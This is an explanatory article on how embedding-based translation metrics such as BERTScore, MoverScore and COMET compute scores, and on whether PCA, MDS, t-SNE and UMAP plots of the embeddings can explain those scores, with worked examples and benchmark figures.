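# Visualising word embeddings, and whether the pictures explain a metric's scores

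## How does a metric turn words into vectors and vectors into a score?

A text metric is a program that scores a text for its quality or its similarity to another text. Developers of translation systems, summarisers and chatbots rely on metrics because human grading is slow and costly. A metric usually compares a candidate (the text being scored) with a reference (a text that a person wrote for the same purpose) and returns a single number. Older metrics count the words that the two texts share. Many newer ones first replace each word with a list of numbers, called an embedding or vector, and calculate the score from these lists.

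Suppose a metric gives one translation of a sentence 0.91 and another 0.84, and someone wants to know why. Researchers commonly reduce the embeddings to two dimensions, plot them and look for points that lie close together. Whether the plot shows why the second translation scored lower depends first on what the metric computed from the vectors, which varies a good deal between metrics.

### Static and contextual embeddings

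BLEU, for years the standard metric in machine translation, counts the short word sequences that a candidate translation shares with a reference translation. *BERTScore* (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019) gives an example where this fails. For the reference "people like foreign cars", BLEU scores "people like visiting places abroad" higher than "consumers prefer imported cars", because the first shares "people like" with the reference and the correct paraphrase shares only "cars".

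Embeddings avoid this problem because a word's numbers can reflect how people use it, whatever its spelling. In 1957, the linguist J. R. Firth wrote that a word is characterised by the company it keeps. The toolkit word2vec, which Tomas Mikolov's team created in 2013, applies this idea by training a small neural network to predict words from their neighbours in a large body of text. The training adjusts every word's vector to improve the predictions. Words that occur in similar surroundings, such as "foreign" and "imported", end up with similar vectors. The individual numbers in a vector have no meaning assigned in advance.

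Word2vec embeddings are static, which means each word has the same vector in every sentence. For example, "club" has the same vector in "golf club" and "club sandwich".

BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, produces contextual embeddings, which depend on the surrounding words. A tokeniser first splits the text into tokens, keeping common words whole and breaking rare ones into pieces. Each token gets a starting vector. A stack of layers then recomputes every token's vector, with each layer mixing in information from the other tokens' vectors, so "club" has a different vector in every sentence. The base version has twelve layers, and each of its vectors has 768 numbers. BERT's developers trained it by hiding some of the tokens in ordinary text and adjusting the model until it predicted them well from the rest.

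Each layer of a model produces its own set of vectors, so the designer of a metric has to choose which layer to use. Zhang and colleagues tested the layers of each model on older translation data and kept the one that worked best, which was not always the last. A plot of a model's final layer may therefore show different vectors from the ones used to compute the score.

### Cosine similarity

Most comparisons between embeddings use the cosine of the angle between two vectors. For vectors **a** and **b** it is

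$$\cos(\mathbf{a},\mathbf{b})=\frac{\mathbf{a}\cdot\mathbf{b}}{\|\mathbf{a}\|\,\|\mathbf{b}\|}=\frac{\sum_i a_i b_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i a_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i b_i^2}}$$

The top line multiplies the two vectors position by position and adds up the results. The bottom line divides that sum by the product of their lengths. For (3, 4) and (4, 3), the products add up to 24 and both lengths are 5, so the cosine is 24/25, or 0.96. Doubling the first vector to (6, 8) doesn't change the cosine, which depends only on direction. Two vectors that point the same way have a cosine of 1, vectors at a right angle have 0, and opposite vectors have −1. Programs often scale every vector to length 1 beforehand, so the cosine is just the sum of the products.

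The same invented example applies to all the metrics below. The reference is "dog bites man" and the candidate is "man bites dog", which uses the same words to describe the reverse event. Assume that two occurrences of the same word have a cosine similarity of 0.90 and that any two different words have 0.50. The value for the same word is below 1 because the embeddings are contextual, and "dog" comes first in one sentence and last in the other. Static embeddings would give exactly 1.

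| Reference token | "man" (candidate) | "bites" (candidate) | "dog" (candidate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "dog" | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| "bites" | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| "man" | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

### One vector for each sentence

The simplest embedding metric averages the token vectors of each sentence and takes the cosine between the two averages. With static embeddings, "man bites dog" scores exactly 1.00, a perfect match, against "dog bites man", because an average does not depend on the order of its terms.

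Contextual embeddings change this only slightly. The nine cosines in the table add up to 5.7. If different words within one sentence also have a cosine of 0.50, the corresponding sum for each sentence with itself is 6.0 (three tokens matched with themselves at 1, plus six pairings at 0.50). For token vectors of length 1, the cosine between the two sentence averages is the ratio of these sums, 5.7/6.0 or 0.95. Every word differs from its counterpart in the other sentence by more than the two averages differ from each other, so averaging has hidden part of the difference between the tokens.

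Sentence-BERT, a widely used modification of BERT, improves on a plain average by training the model on pairs and triples of sentences, so that the cosine between sentence vectors follows the similarity of the sentences more closely. How far it would separate the two bites depends on the training examples. With either method, the metric compares two points, one per sentence, and the score doesn't show which words brought them closer together or moved them further apart.

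### BERTScore

BERTScore keeps the tokens separate. It computes the full table of cosines between reference tokens and candidate tokens, and then picks out the best value in each row and each column. For a reference with *k* tokens **r**₁ … **r**ₖ and a candidate with *m* tokens **c**₁ … **c**ₘ, all of length 1, Zhang and colleagues define

$$R=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\max_{j}\ \mathbf{r}_i\cdot\mathbf{c}_j \qquad P=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\max_{i}\ \mathbf{r}_i\cdot\mathbf{c}_j \qquad F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

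Recall, *R*, matches each token in the reference to the most similar token in the candidate, so it drops when the candidate leaves something out. Precision, *P*, matches each candidate token to the most similar reference token, so it drops when the candidate adds something. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two and lies nearer the lower one. The matching is greedy, meaning that each token is matched to the most similar one even if another token has already been matched to it.

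For "man bites dog" the calculation is short. The highest value in every row of the table is 0.90, and so is the highest value in every column:

- recall = (0.90 + 0.90 + 0.90) / 3 = 0.90
- precision = (0.90 + 0.90 + 0.90) / 3 = 0.90
- F1 = (2 × 0.90 × 0.90) / (0.90 + 0.90) = 0.90

The formula matches "dog" with "dog" and "man" with "man", regardless of who bit whom. The candidate "dog bites" leaves out the victim but gets the rest right. If the cosines stay the same, its precision is still 0.90, but the best match for "man" in the reference now has a cosine of 0.50. Recall falls to 0.77 and F1 to 0.83. The incomplete sentence therefore scores well below the false one, because the score depends so heavily on shared words.

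BERTScore also has an option to give rare words more weight, on the ground that they are better clues to a sentence's subject. Each token *w* is weighted by its inverse document frequency (idf), which is minus the logarithm of the share of reference sentences that contain *w*. "Lifeboat" would therefore get a much larger weight than "the", whose weight would be almost zero. The weighting doesn't change the score in the example, because every match there scores 0.90 and so any weighted average is also 0.90.

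The example is too harsh on the metric because its cosines are invented. In a real model, word order affects the vectors, which is the only way a reversal can change the score, and it does so to some extent. Zhang and colleagues tested BERTScore on PAWS, a set of sentence pairs that share many words but often differ in meaning, and found it more robust than the other metrics they tried. A researcher trying to explain the difference between 0.91 and 0.84 also needs to consider the scale, because raw BERTScore values fall within a narrow range.

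### MoverScore

Greedy matching lets several tokens share one partner. MoverScore (Zhao, Peyrard and colleagues, 2019), developed at about the same time, rules this out by treating the comparison as a transport problem. Each token in the candidate holds some weight, and each token in the reference has room for some. The weights come from idf and add up to 1 on each side. The program moves all the weight from the candidate to the reference in the way that minimises the total of weight multiplied by distance moved, where distance is the straight-line (Euclidean) distance between two tokens' vectors.

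In symbols, let $C_{ij}$ be the distance from candidate token *i* to reference token *j*, and $F_{ij}$ the weight that moves between them. The metric computes

$$\min_{F\ge 0}\ \sum_{i,j}F_{ij}C_{ij}\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_j F_{ij}=f_i,\quad \sum_i F_{ij}=g_j$$

where $f_i$ is the weight of candidate token *i* and $g_j$ that of reference token *j*. The two conditions say that every token in the candidate must send off its whole weight and every token in the reference must receive its whole share. The result is a distance, so a lower number means a closer match.

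For vectors of length 1, a cosine of 0.90 corresponds to a distance of about 0.45, and a cosine of 0.50 to a distance of 1. With equal weights of one third, the plan with the smallest weighted distance moves each word of "man bites dog" to the same word in the reference, for a total of 0.45. Three words that each had a cosine of 0.50 with every reference word would give a total of 1.00. MoverScore therefore makes the same pairings as BERTScore here, and neither calculation uses the roles of dog and man.

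The two metrics treat a candidate such as "dog dog dog" differently. All three tokens can match the one "dog" in the reference, so BERTScore's precision is still 0.90, and only its recall, 0.63, reflects the fault. In MoverScore's transport problem, the reference "dog" can receive only one third of the weight. The other two thirds must go to "bites" and "man", which raises the transport cost to 0.82. Zhao and colleagues call BERTScore's alignment hard and MoverScore's soft, because a token in MoverScore can divide its weight among several partners. They also prove that BERTScore's precision and recall fit the same formula, but with a flow that is not optimised.

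MoverScore can also compare pairs of neighbouring words, but this restores less of the lost word order than one might expect. The vector for a pair is a weighted sum of the vectors of its two words, and a sum does not depend on order. With the cosines of the example and equal weights, "dog bites" in the reference has a cosine of 0.93 with "bites dog" in the candidate and only 0.80 with "man bites", so the optimal plan again matches the dog with the dog.

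### COMET

Sentence-vector similarity, BERTScore and MoverScore all apply a fixed formula to the vectors. For the last step, COMET instead uses a neural network trained on human ratings. Rei, Stewart and colleagues (2020) built COMET for translation, and its inputs are the source text, the candidate translation and the reference translation.

A multilingual model, XLM-RoBERTa, computes token vectors for each text separately. COMET combines the layers in a weighted mix whose weights come from training, and averages the tokens into one vector per text: **s** for the source, **c** for the candidate and **r** for the reference. It then builds a longer vector out of six parts:

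$$\mathbf{x}=[\,\mathbf{c};\ \mathbf{r};\ \mathbf{c}\odot\mathbf{s};\ \mathbf{c}\odot\mathbf{r};\ |\mathbf{c}-\mathbf{s}|;\ |\mathbf{c}-\mathbf{r}|\,]$$

The sign ⊙ means multiplication position by position, and the bars mean the absolute difference at each position. With 768 numbers per text, **x** has 4,608, which a feed-forward network turns into one score. The list omits the source vector itself because Rei and colleagues found that it added very little. Including it helped in 8 of 18 language pairs, and in those 8 it raised their measure of agreement with human judges by an average of 0.0009.

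Training compares the network's output with human ratings, which can take several forms, and adjusts the network to reduce the squared error. One version of COMET learned from about 173,000 translations and the amount of editing each needed, and another from 12,000 customer-support messages in which annotators had marked minor, major and critical errors. XLM-RoBERTa stays fixed during the first pass through the data. After that, its weights change along with the rest, so a plot of the original XLM-RoBERTa vectors would not show the embeddings that a finished COMET model uses.

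The example does not determine what score COMET would give "man bites dog". The averages **c** and **r** are close together, with a cosine of 0.95. But the network can penalise a small difference heavily at certain positions, if such differences went with bad ratings in the training data, and ignore a larger one elsewhere. Two candidates at the same distance from the reference can therefore receive different scores. For someone reading a plot, this matters more than the choice between greedy matching and transport, because distance alone no longer determines the score, even when the plot shows it correctly.

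COMET also has a ranking version, whose score depends only on the candidate translation's distances to the source and the reference. It is trained on pairs of translations in which people preferred one to the other. Training reshapes the embedding space so that the preferred translation lies closer to the source and the reference than the other one does.

Training on human ratings improved the scores. WMT, a yearly conference on machine translation, runs a contest that tests how well metrics agree with human judges. On its 2019 English-to-German data, Rei and colleagues measured how often each metric gave the higher score to the translation in a pair that the judges preferred. They reported the result as Kendall's tau, the share of agreements minus the share of disagreements. BLEU reached 0.248, BERTScore 0.363 and the ranking version of COMET 0.427, which correspond to agreement on about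 62, 68 and 71 per cent of the pairs.

### Which metrics are in use now

Trained metrics and prompted language models are the main competing ways to score translations today. *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval* (Juraska, Domhan and colleagues, 2025) describes MetricX-25, a recent trained metric from Google built on the open language model Gemma 3. The metric takes the source, reference and candidate together as one text, and a final layer outputs the score, so there are no separate candidate and reference vectors to plot against each other. In the prompted approach, the user asks a general language model for a score.

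Neither approach won outright in the WMT contest of 2025, which Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, describe. The organisers measured agreement with human raters in two ways. At system level a metric has to rank whole translation systems; at segment level it has to rank different translations of the same passage. These are averages over the 14 language pairs that had references:

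| Metric | How it works | System level | Segment level |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | language model as judge | 0.849 | 0.489 |
| TASER-Ref | reasoning model (OpenAI o3) as judge | 0.846 | 0.549 |
| YiSi-1 | similarity of contextual embeddings | 0.791 | 0.558 |
| chrF | count of shared character sequences | 0.789 | 0.554 |
| BERTScore | similarity of contextual embeddings | 0.770 | 0.553 |
| MetricX-25 | trained on human ratings | 0.711 | 0.530 |
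| COMET-22 | trained on human ratings | 0.709 | 0.539 |

Language models came first at system level. At segment level, which the question about 0.91 and 0.84 concerns, the old similarity metrics took the top three places, and one of them uses no embeddings. Lavie and colleagues call the result surprising and do not claim to explain it. They point out that the passages were longer than in earlier years and that the organisers had picked difficult ones. One unusual year is weak evidence against trained metrics that had done well previously.

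Work from 2026 leans towards language models, including small ones. *Pterodactyl* (Garland and Berger, 2026), an entry in that year's contest, prompts GPT-5.4 for a score without requiring a list of errors or a justification. In *CompactQE*, Guttmann, Fraś and colleagues report that open models with fewer than 30 billion parameters agree with human judges at system level better than traditional neural metrics do. According to the programme in Machine Translate's *WMT26*, the organisers subtitled their 2026 findings "Compact Open Models are Competitive Quality Evaluators".

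Embedding similarity is still widely used. WMT (2026) planned to include BERTScore and YiSi-1 among its baselines for comparison with the new entries. Outside such contests, BERTScore serves as a quick check wherever a reference text exists, as in *Instructor-Worker Large Language Model System for Policy Recommendation* (2025), a case study on air quality during the Los Angeles wildfires. Search also relies on embedding similarity. The program embeds a query and a collection of texts, then returns the texts nearest to the query. *Model-Based Quality Assessment for Massively Multilingual Parallel Data* (Ibrahim, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how well four embedding models could retrieve a sentence's translation in another language, across 6,654 source-target language pairs.

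## How is a space of hundreds of dimensions drawn on a page?

A BERT vector has 768 numbers, but a point on a page has only two, its horizontal and vertical positions. A projection is a rule that reduces a vector's numbers to two, or to three for a plot the reader can rotate. This loses some information, and the common projections differ in what they keep. Principal component analysis (PCA) keeps the directions in which the points vary most. Multidimensional scaling keeps distances, while t-SNE and UMAP keep near neighbours.

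The input is a table with one row per point. A row can hold the vector of one token, which suits BERTScore, or the vector of a whole sentence. The analyst also has to choose how to measure the distance between rows. According to their documentation, scikit-learn's *sklearn.manifold.TSNE* and umap-learn's *UMAP API Guide*, two widely used programs take straight-line distance unless the user picks something else. For vectors of length 1, a simple formula connects this distance to the cosine that most text metrics use:

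$$\|\mathbf{a}-\mathbf{b}\|^2=2-2\cos(\mathbf{a},\mathbf{b})$$

Scaling every vector to length 1 beforehand therefore gives each point the same neighbours in the same order under either measure. Without this scaling, two vectors that point the same way can be plotted far apart because one is longer.

The six tokens of "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" are a useful test of all four methods. As before, the two tokens of the same word are 0.45 apart, and any other two tokens are 1 apart, whether or not they share a sentence. BERTScore was 0.90 instead of 1 only because of the three gaps of 0.45, so a plot would have to show those gaps to explain the score.

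### Principal component analysis

PCA is the oldest of the four methods and the simplest to calculate. An example that reduces two numbers per vector to one shows all the steps. The points (7, 4), (6, 5), (3, 2) and (4, 1) have an average of (5, 3). The program subtracts this average from every point, which centres the points on zero without changing the distances between them. It then finds the direction along which the centred points spread out most. In this example, that direction is the diagonal (1, 1), scaled to length 1. A point's coordinate along a direction is its dot product with that direction.

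| Point | After centring | Along the diagonal | Across the diagonal |
|---|---|---|---|
| (7, 4) | (2, 1) | 2.12 | 0.71 |
| (6, 5) | (1, 2) | 2.12 | −0.71 |
| (3, 2) | (−2, −1) | −2.12 | −0.71 |
| (4, 1) | (−1, −2) | −2.12 | 0.71 |

The variance along a direction is the average of the squared coordinates. It is 4.5 along the diagonal and 0.5 across it, 5 in total. Keeping only the diagonal coordinate preserves 4.5/5, or 90 per cent, of the variance. Statisticians call this share the "variance explained", although it is only the fraction of the total spread that the projection keeps. The points (7, 4) and (6, 5) were 1.41 apart before the projection, and both have the coordinate 2.12 after it.

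With 768 numbers per vector, the program finds the directions from the covariance matrix, which records how each pair of the 768 numbers varies together. For *n* points **x**ᵢ with average **x̄**, the matrix and its directions are

$$S=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}(\mathbf{x}_i-\bar{\mathbf{x}})(\mathbf{x}_i-\bar{\mathbf{x}})^{\top},\qquad S\,\mathbf{v}_k=\lambda_k\,\mathbf{v}_k$$

The solutions **v**ₖ, the eigenvectors of the matrix, lie at right angles to each other, and λₖ is the variance along **v**ₖ. The program sorts them by variance, keeps the top two and plots each point at

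$$\mathbf{y}_i=\big(\mathbf{v}_1\cdot(\mathbf{x}_i-\bar{\mathbf{x}}),\ \ \mathbf{v}_2\cdot(\mathbf{x}_i-\bar{\mathbf{x}})\big),\qquad \text{variance explained}=\frac{\lambda_1+\lambda_2}{\lambda_1+\dots+\lambda_{768}}$$

The six tokens vary in only five directions, with variances in the proportions 9 : 9 : 1 : 1 : 1. The two largest account for 18/21, or 86 per cent, of the total, which most analysts would consider very good. The plot is an equilateral triangle with "dog", "bites" and "man" at its corners. The two tokens of each word fall on exactly the same spot, because they differ only in the three directions that PCA dropped. A reader would see two identical sentences, with no sign of why the score was below 1.

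PCA has the advantage that each axis is a fixed weighted sum of the 768 original numbers, and an analyst can look up the weights. For this reason, McInnes, Healy and Melville (2018), in *UMAP*, recommend PCA over their own method where interpretation matters most. But none of the 768 numbers has an assigned meaning, so a weighted sum of them need not match a named property, such as tense or politeness.

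### Multidimensional scaling

Multidimensional scaling (MDS) works from the distances themselves. Let δᵢⱼ be the original distance between points *i* and *j*, and **y**ᵢ the position of point *i* on the page. The program searches for the layout with the lowest stress, which is the sum of the squared errors over all pairs:

$$\text{stress}=\sum_{i<j}\big(\delta_{ij}-\|\mathbf{y}_i-\mathbf{y}_j\|\big)^2$$

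Some versions divide this by a total of squared distances, so that the result does not depend on the units. The program starts from some arrangement and repeatedly shifts the points to lower the stress, until the improvement is negligible. scikit-learn's *MDS* has an option to repeat the search from several starting arrangements. It also has a non-metric version, which is meant to preserve only the order of the distances, from shortest to longest.

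MDS draws the six tokens differently from PCA. The PCA triangle has a stress of 0.63, of which 0.60 comes from the three hidden gaps. Moving the two tokens of each word 0.3 apart, along a slightly larger circle through the corners, lowers the stress to 0.20 and makes the gaps visible. But a flat page can't show all fifteen distances correctly, and those between different words, which should all be 1, now range from 0.83 to 1.13. A reader might wrongly conclude that one "dog" is closer to one "bites" than to the other.

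An older variant, classical scaling, finds its layout by matrix algebra without any search. If the distances are straight-line distances, the result is the same as the PCA plot. Van der Maaten and Hinton (2008), in *Visualizing Data using t-SNE*, object that classical scaling concentrates on points that are far apart and neglects the distances between close ones. Sammon mapping, a variant from 1969, corrects for this by dividing each squared error by the original distance:

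$$C=\frac{1}{\sum_{i\ne j}\delta_{ij}}\sum_{i\neq j}\frac{\big(\delta_{ij}-\|\mathbf{y}_i-\mathbf{y}_j\|\big)^2}{\delta_{ij}}$$

An error in a distance of 0.45 then adds more than twice as much to the total as an equal error in a distance of 1. Van der Maaten and Hinton consider this an overcorrection. If two points almost coincide, a tiny error in their distance adds a lot to the total, so the layout depends heavily on differences among the smallest distances.

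### t-SNE

t-SNE stands for t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding, where "embedding" means the layout on the page, not the model's vectors. The method converts distances between points into probabilities of being neighbours, then arranges the points on the page so that their probabilities match the original ones.

For each point *i*, the program centres a bell curve (a Gaussian) on it and gives every other point *j* a share according to the height of the curve at *j*:

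$$p_{j|i}=\frac{\exp(-\|\mathbf{x}_i-\mathbf{x}_j\|^2/2\sigma_i^2)}{\sum_{k\neq i}\exp(-\|\mathbf{x}_i-\mathbf{x}_k\|^2/2\sigma_i^2)}$$

The shares of all the other points add up to 1. Close points get large shares, and distant ones get almost nothing. The width of the curve, σᵢ, differs from point to point. The user sets it indirectly by choosing the perplexity, a number that van der Maaten and Hinton describe as a smooth measure of how many effective neighbours a point has:

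$$\text{perplexity}=2^{H_i},\qquad H_i=-\sum_j p_{j|i}\log_2 p_{j|i}$$

A point with *k* equally likely neighbours has a perplexity of *k*. The program widens or narrows each curve until every point has the chosen perplexity, so the curves are narrow where points are crowded and wide where they are sparse. With a perplexity of 3, each of the six tokens gives a share of 2/3 to the other token of the same word and 1/12 to each of the remaining four.

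The share that *i* gives *j* can differ from the share that *j* gives *i*, so the program averages the two and divides by the number of points, $n$, to get one probability per pair, $p_{ij}=(p_{j|i}+p_{i|j})/2n$.

On the page, the program uses another curve, the Student t-distribution with one degree of freedom:

$$q_{ij}=\frac{(1+\|\mathbf{y}_i-\mathbf{y}_j\|^2)^{-1}}{\sum_{k\neq l}(1+\|\mathbf{y}_k-\mathbf{y}_l\|^2)^{-1}}$$

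This curve has a heavy tail, meaning that it falls off slowly. Van der Maaten and Hinton chose it because a page has too little area to hold all the points that should lie at a moderate distance from a given one. In ten dimensions, eleven points can all be equally far from each other, whereas in a plane only three can. The predecessor of t-SNE used a bell curve on the page as well, and the points crowded together in the middle. The heavy tail lets the program place them further out. Before the division that makes the probabilities add up to 1, a bell curve $e^{-d^2}$ gives a pair at distance 2 a similarity of 0.018, which the heavy-tailed curve reaches only at a distance of 7.3. A distance of 0.5 becomes only 0.53. The heavy tail therefore widens the spaces between groups of points much more than the spaces within them.

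To compare the two sets of probabilities, t-SNE uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 if they agree and positive otherwise:

$$C=\sum_{i\ne j}p_{ij}\,\ln\frac{p_{ij}}{q_{ij}}$$

t-SNE penalises placing a pair too far apart much more than placing it too close together. If a pair has an original probability of 0.10 but only 0.01 on the page, because its points are too far apart, its term in the sum is 0.10 × ln 10, or 0.23. If the numbers are reversed, because the points are too close together, the term is −0.02. This second error is penalised only indirectly, because the page probabilities add up to 1 and a pair that has too much leaves less for the others. As a result, t-SNE gives much more weight to keeping neighbours together than to keeping distant points apart.

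The program lowers the divergence by gradient descent. It calculates how the divergence would change if each point moved slightly, takes a small step in the direction that reduces it, and repeats. The gradient for point *i* is

$$\frac{\partial C}{\partial \mathbf{y}_i}=4\sum_j (p_{ij}-q_{ij})(\mathbf{y}_i-\mathbf{y}_j)(1+\|\mathbf{y}_i-\mathbf{y}_j\|^2)^{-1}$$

Each term acts like a spring between two points. The step pulls the points together if the original probability is higher than the one on the page, and pushes them apart if it is lower.

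Van der Maaten and Hinton started with the points scattered at random very near the centre and took 1,000 steps. During the first 50, they multiplied all the original probabilities by 4. This "early exaggeration" produces tight clumps with empty space between them, which lets whole clumps move past each other. Different starts can lead to different layouts, although they found that the quality varied little between runs. scikit-learn now starts from a PCA plot by default, which its documentation describes as usually more stable. Its default perplexity is 30 and its default exaggeration factor is 12. The documentation also recommends first using PCA to reduce very long vectors to about 50 numbers, so a published t-SNE plot may be the product of two projections.

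The method preserves neighbourhoods well on suitable data. Van der Maaten and Hinton plotted 6,000 images of handwritten digits, using a larger set of 60,000 to work out which were neighbours. They then guessed the digit in each image from the image nearest to it. The guesses were wrong 5.75 per cent of the time with the original 784 numbers per image and 5.13 per cent with the two coordinates on the plot. The program was not given the digit labels, which were used in the plot only to colour the points.

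The best t-SNE layout for the six tokens can be worked out by hand. It puts both tokens of each word on one spot, and the three spots form an equilateral triangle with sides of √7, about 2.65. The probabilities on the page then equal the original ones exactly, so the divergence is zero. By t-SNE's measure this is a perfect fit, even though the plot hides the gap between the two tokens of each word. Raising the perplexity to 4 only shrinks the sides to 1.73.

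The plot would also be the same if the cosine between two tokens of the same word were 0.60 instead of 0.90. BERTScore would fall from 0.90 to 0.60, but the program would narrow the bell curves until the perplexity was 3 again, and every probability would be unchanged. The PCA plot would change, because its triangle would shrink and the variance explained would drop from 86 to 50 per cent. Real vectors are less regular than these, but the program adjusts the widths of the curves in the same way.

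Short texts also cause a practical problem, because scikit-learn requires the perplexity to be lower than the number of points. The default of 30 therefore fails on a pair of short sentences. An analyst can lower the perplexity or add tokens from other texts, but adding tokens makes the position of "dog" depend partly on texts that were not used to compute the score.

### UMAP

UMAP, short for uniform manifold approximation and projection, has a theoretical justification in topology, but the program itself builds a network of neighbours and then draws it. For each point, it finds the nearest *k* others and connects them with links of different weights. If ρᵢ is the distance from point *i* to its nearest neighbour, the link from *i* to a neighbour *j* has the weight

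$$w_{i\to j}=\exp\!\left(-\frac{\max(0,\ d(\mathbf{x}_i,\mathbf{x}_j)-\rho_i)}{\sigma_i}\right)$$

The program picks σᵢ so that the weights from each point add up to log₂ *k*. Subtracting ρᵢ gives the nearest neighbour a weight of 1, however far away it is. With *k* = 5, each of the six tokens has a link of weight 1 to the other token of the same word and links of weight 0.33 to the remaining four. These weights would also be the same if the same-word cosine fell from 0.90 to 0.60.

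Two points can each have a link to the other, and the weights of these links, *a* and *b*, can differ. The program merges the two links into one of weight *a* + *b* − *ab*. Topos Institute's *Understanding UMAP* (2024) explains the formula by treating the weights as probabilities, so the merged weight is the probability that at least one of the two links exists. For example, two links of weight 0.33 merge into one of weight 0.55.

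To draw the network, UMAP gives each pair of points on the page a similarity $v_{ij}=1/(1+a\,d^{2b})$, where *d* is their distance on the page and *a* and *b* are constants that set the shape of the curve. According to McInnes and colleagues, the layout should minimise the cross-entropy between the merged weights and these similarities. Leaving out a part that doesn't depend on the layout, this is

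$$-\sum_{i<j}\Big[w_{ij}\ln v_{ij}+(1-w_{ij})\ln(1-v_{ij})\Big]$$

The part with $w_{ij}$ pulls linked points together, and the part with $1-w_{ij}$ pushes unlinked points apart. There are far too many unlinked pairs to process them all, so the program samples them. Each time it pulls two linked points together, it also picks a few points at random, five by default, and pushes one of the two away from them. The starting layout, called "spectral", is calculated from the network. McInnes and colleagues used this approach with cosine distance to plot 3 million word2vec vectors in about 200 minutes, whereas t-SNE took several days.

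Users mostly adjust two settings:

- `n_neighbors` is the number *k* of neighbours per point, 15 by default. Low values bring out fine detail and tend to break the plot into many small islands. High values show the broad arrangement and blur the detail.
- `min_dist` determines how tightly points can pack together on the page, and is 0.1 by default. McInnes and colleagues call it essentially aesthetic.

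The Topos Institute acknowledges that people may choose `n_neighbors` by running UMAP with several values and keeping the plot that looks best. The distance between two neighbouring tokens on a UMAP plot therefore depends partly on their taste, as well as on the model.

### What UMAP really optimises

Damrich and Hamprecht (2021), in *On UMAP's true loss function*, showed that UMAP does not minimise the formula above. The cause is the random sampling. In the published formula, almost every unlinked pair repels with a weight close to 1. Damrich and Hamprecht calculated the average effect of the sampling and found that the weight is really

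$$\frac{(d_i+d_j)\,m}{2n}$$

where *dᵢ* is the sum of the link weights at point *i*, *m* is the number of random points per pull and *n* is the total number of points. For 10,000 tokens and the default settings, *dᵢ* is about 3.9 and the repulsion has a weight of only 0.002. (The derivation requires a small change to the program, which pushes the random points away too. They checked that this made no visible difference to the plots.)

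Repulsion this weak changes what the layout aims for. The similarity on the page that minimises the true formula for a pair is

$$v^{*}_{ij}=\frac{w_{ij}}{w_{ij}+(d_i+d_j)m/2n}$$

Among the 10,000 tokens, the target is 0.994 for a link of weight 0.33, 0.998 for a link of weight 1, and 0 for an unlinked pair. The differences between the weights almost disappear, so UMAP mainly draws which tokens are among each token's nearest neighbours.

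Damrich and Hamprecht tested this on measurements of cells from the worm *C. elegans*. The published formula gave repulsion an average weight of 0.9999, but the largest effective weight was 0.0043. They also inverted the link weights, so that each cell was linked most strongly to the most distant of its listed neighbours and most weakly to the nearest. The plot looked much the same, if anything slightly better.

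Damrich and Hamprecht also tested UMAP on 1,000 points that already lay in a plane, spread evenly over a ring. The program started from the correct picture, so it did not need to move any points. After 10,000 rounds, it had squeezed the ring almost to a thin line. By the published formula, this result was worse than a layout with every point infinitely far from every other (a loss of about 70,200 against 63,000). They conjecture that UMAP produces attractive plots because the sampling happens to balance attraction and repulsion.

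The repulsion weight falls as the number of points grows, so the finding applies to large sets. With 30 tokens and the same settings, the weight would be about 0.65, and links of weight 1 and 0.33 would have targets of 0.61 and 0.34, so stronger links would still have clearly higher targets. But McInnes and colleagues advise care with fewer than 500 points because the program's shortcuts can produce poor layouts on small sets.

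### The four methods compared

| | What it keeps | Do the axes mean anything? | Do runs differ? | Can a new text be added? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | directions of greatest variance | yes, each is a fixed mix of the original numbers | no, except that an axis may flip | yes, with the same average and directions |
| MDS | all pairwise distances, as far as possible | no | they can, if the starts differ | not directly; the usual remedy is a new run |
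| t-SNE | near neighbours | no | yes, with different random starts or settings | not in the standard program |
| UMAP | the network of nearest neighbours | no | yes, unless the user fixes the random numbers | yes, by a separate function |

Fixing the random numbers makes a program draw the same plot each time, but it doesn't make that plot more correct than the others it could have drawn. McInnes and colleagues found that, for samples from a million cell measurements, UMAP plots resembled the plot of the full set more closely than t-SNE plots did.

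The last column matters to anyone comparing translations. Suppose an analyst has plotted the reference and the candidate that scored 0.91, and wants to add the one that scored 0.84. PCA can place it on the existing plot without moving anything. With t-SNE, the analyst has to run the program again on all three texts, and the first two may move.

### Projections designed by AI agents

The inventors of these methods decided what each one keeps, and users can only adjust the settings. *AutoManifold* (Susam, Kang and Mu, 2026) lets the user choose a priority, such as near neighbours, distances or clear clusters, and has AI agents design a projection for it. The agents, which run on Gemini 3.1 Pro, examine the data, combine known components into a new algorithm, write the code and revise the settings over several rounds. Conventional programs, not the agents, draw the plots and compute the quality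 scores, then return the results to the agents.

Susam and colleagues tested the system on six datasets, mostly biological and none of them text. They compared it with t-SNE, UMAP and PaCMAP, a newer projection that also considers pairs of points at middling distances, after tuning the settings of all three. Six scores measured how well a plot preserved neighbours and distances, how clearly it separated clusters, and how many outliers it contained. The table gives three of these scores for a dataset on ageing, and higher is better for each. Trustworthiness measures how well the plot preserves neighbours, the rank correlation compares the order of distances before and after projection, and the silhouette score measures how clearly the clusters are separated.

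| Projection | Trustworthiness | Rank correlation of distances | Silhouette |
|---|---|---|---|
| t-SNE | 0.978 | 0.483 | 0.235 |
| UMAP | 0.974 | 0.469 | 0.208 |
| PaCMAP | 0.971 | 0.520 | 0.089 |
| Agents, for trustworthiness | 0.979 | 0.431 | 0.212 |
| Agents, for rank correlation | 0.907 | 0.908 | −0.097 |
| Agents, for silhouette | 0.801 | 0.076 | 0.869 |

The agents could barely improve on t-SNE at preserving neighbours, and Susam and colleagues accept that little room for improvement remains. The agents preserved distances and clusters far better than the standard methods did. Steering them with instructions did not always work. When the instruction was to preserve global structure in general, the rank correlation on this dataset was 0.316, below all three standard methods.

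Susam and colleagues conclude that when the agents pursue one property, the others stay within an acceptable range. The last row of the table is hard to reconcile with that. The plot with by far the clearest clusters has a rank correlation of 0.076, so the distances on it are almost unrelated to the distances in the data.

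## What does a flat plot distort, and can a reader tell?

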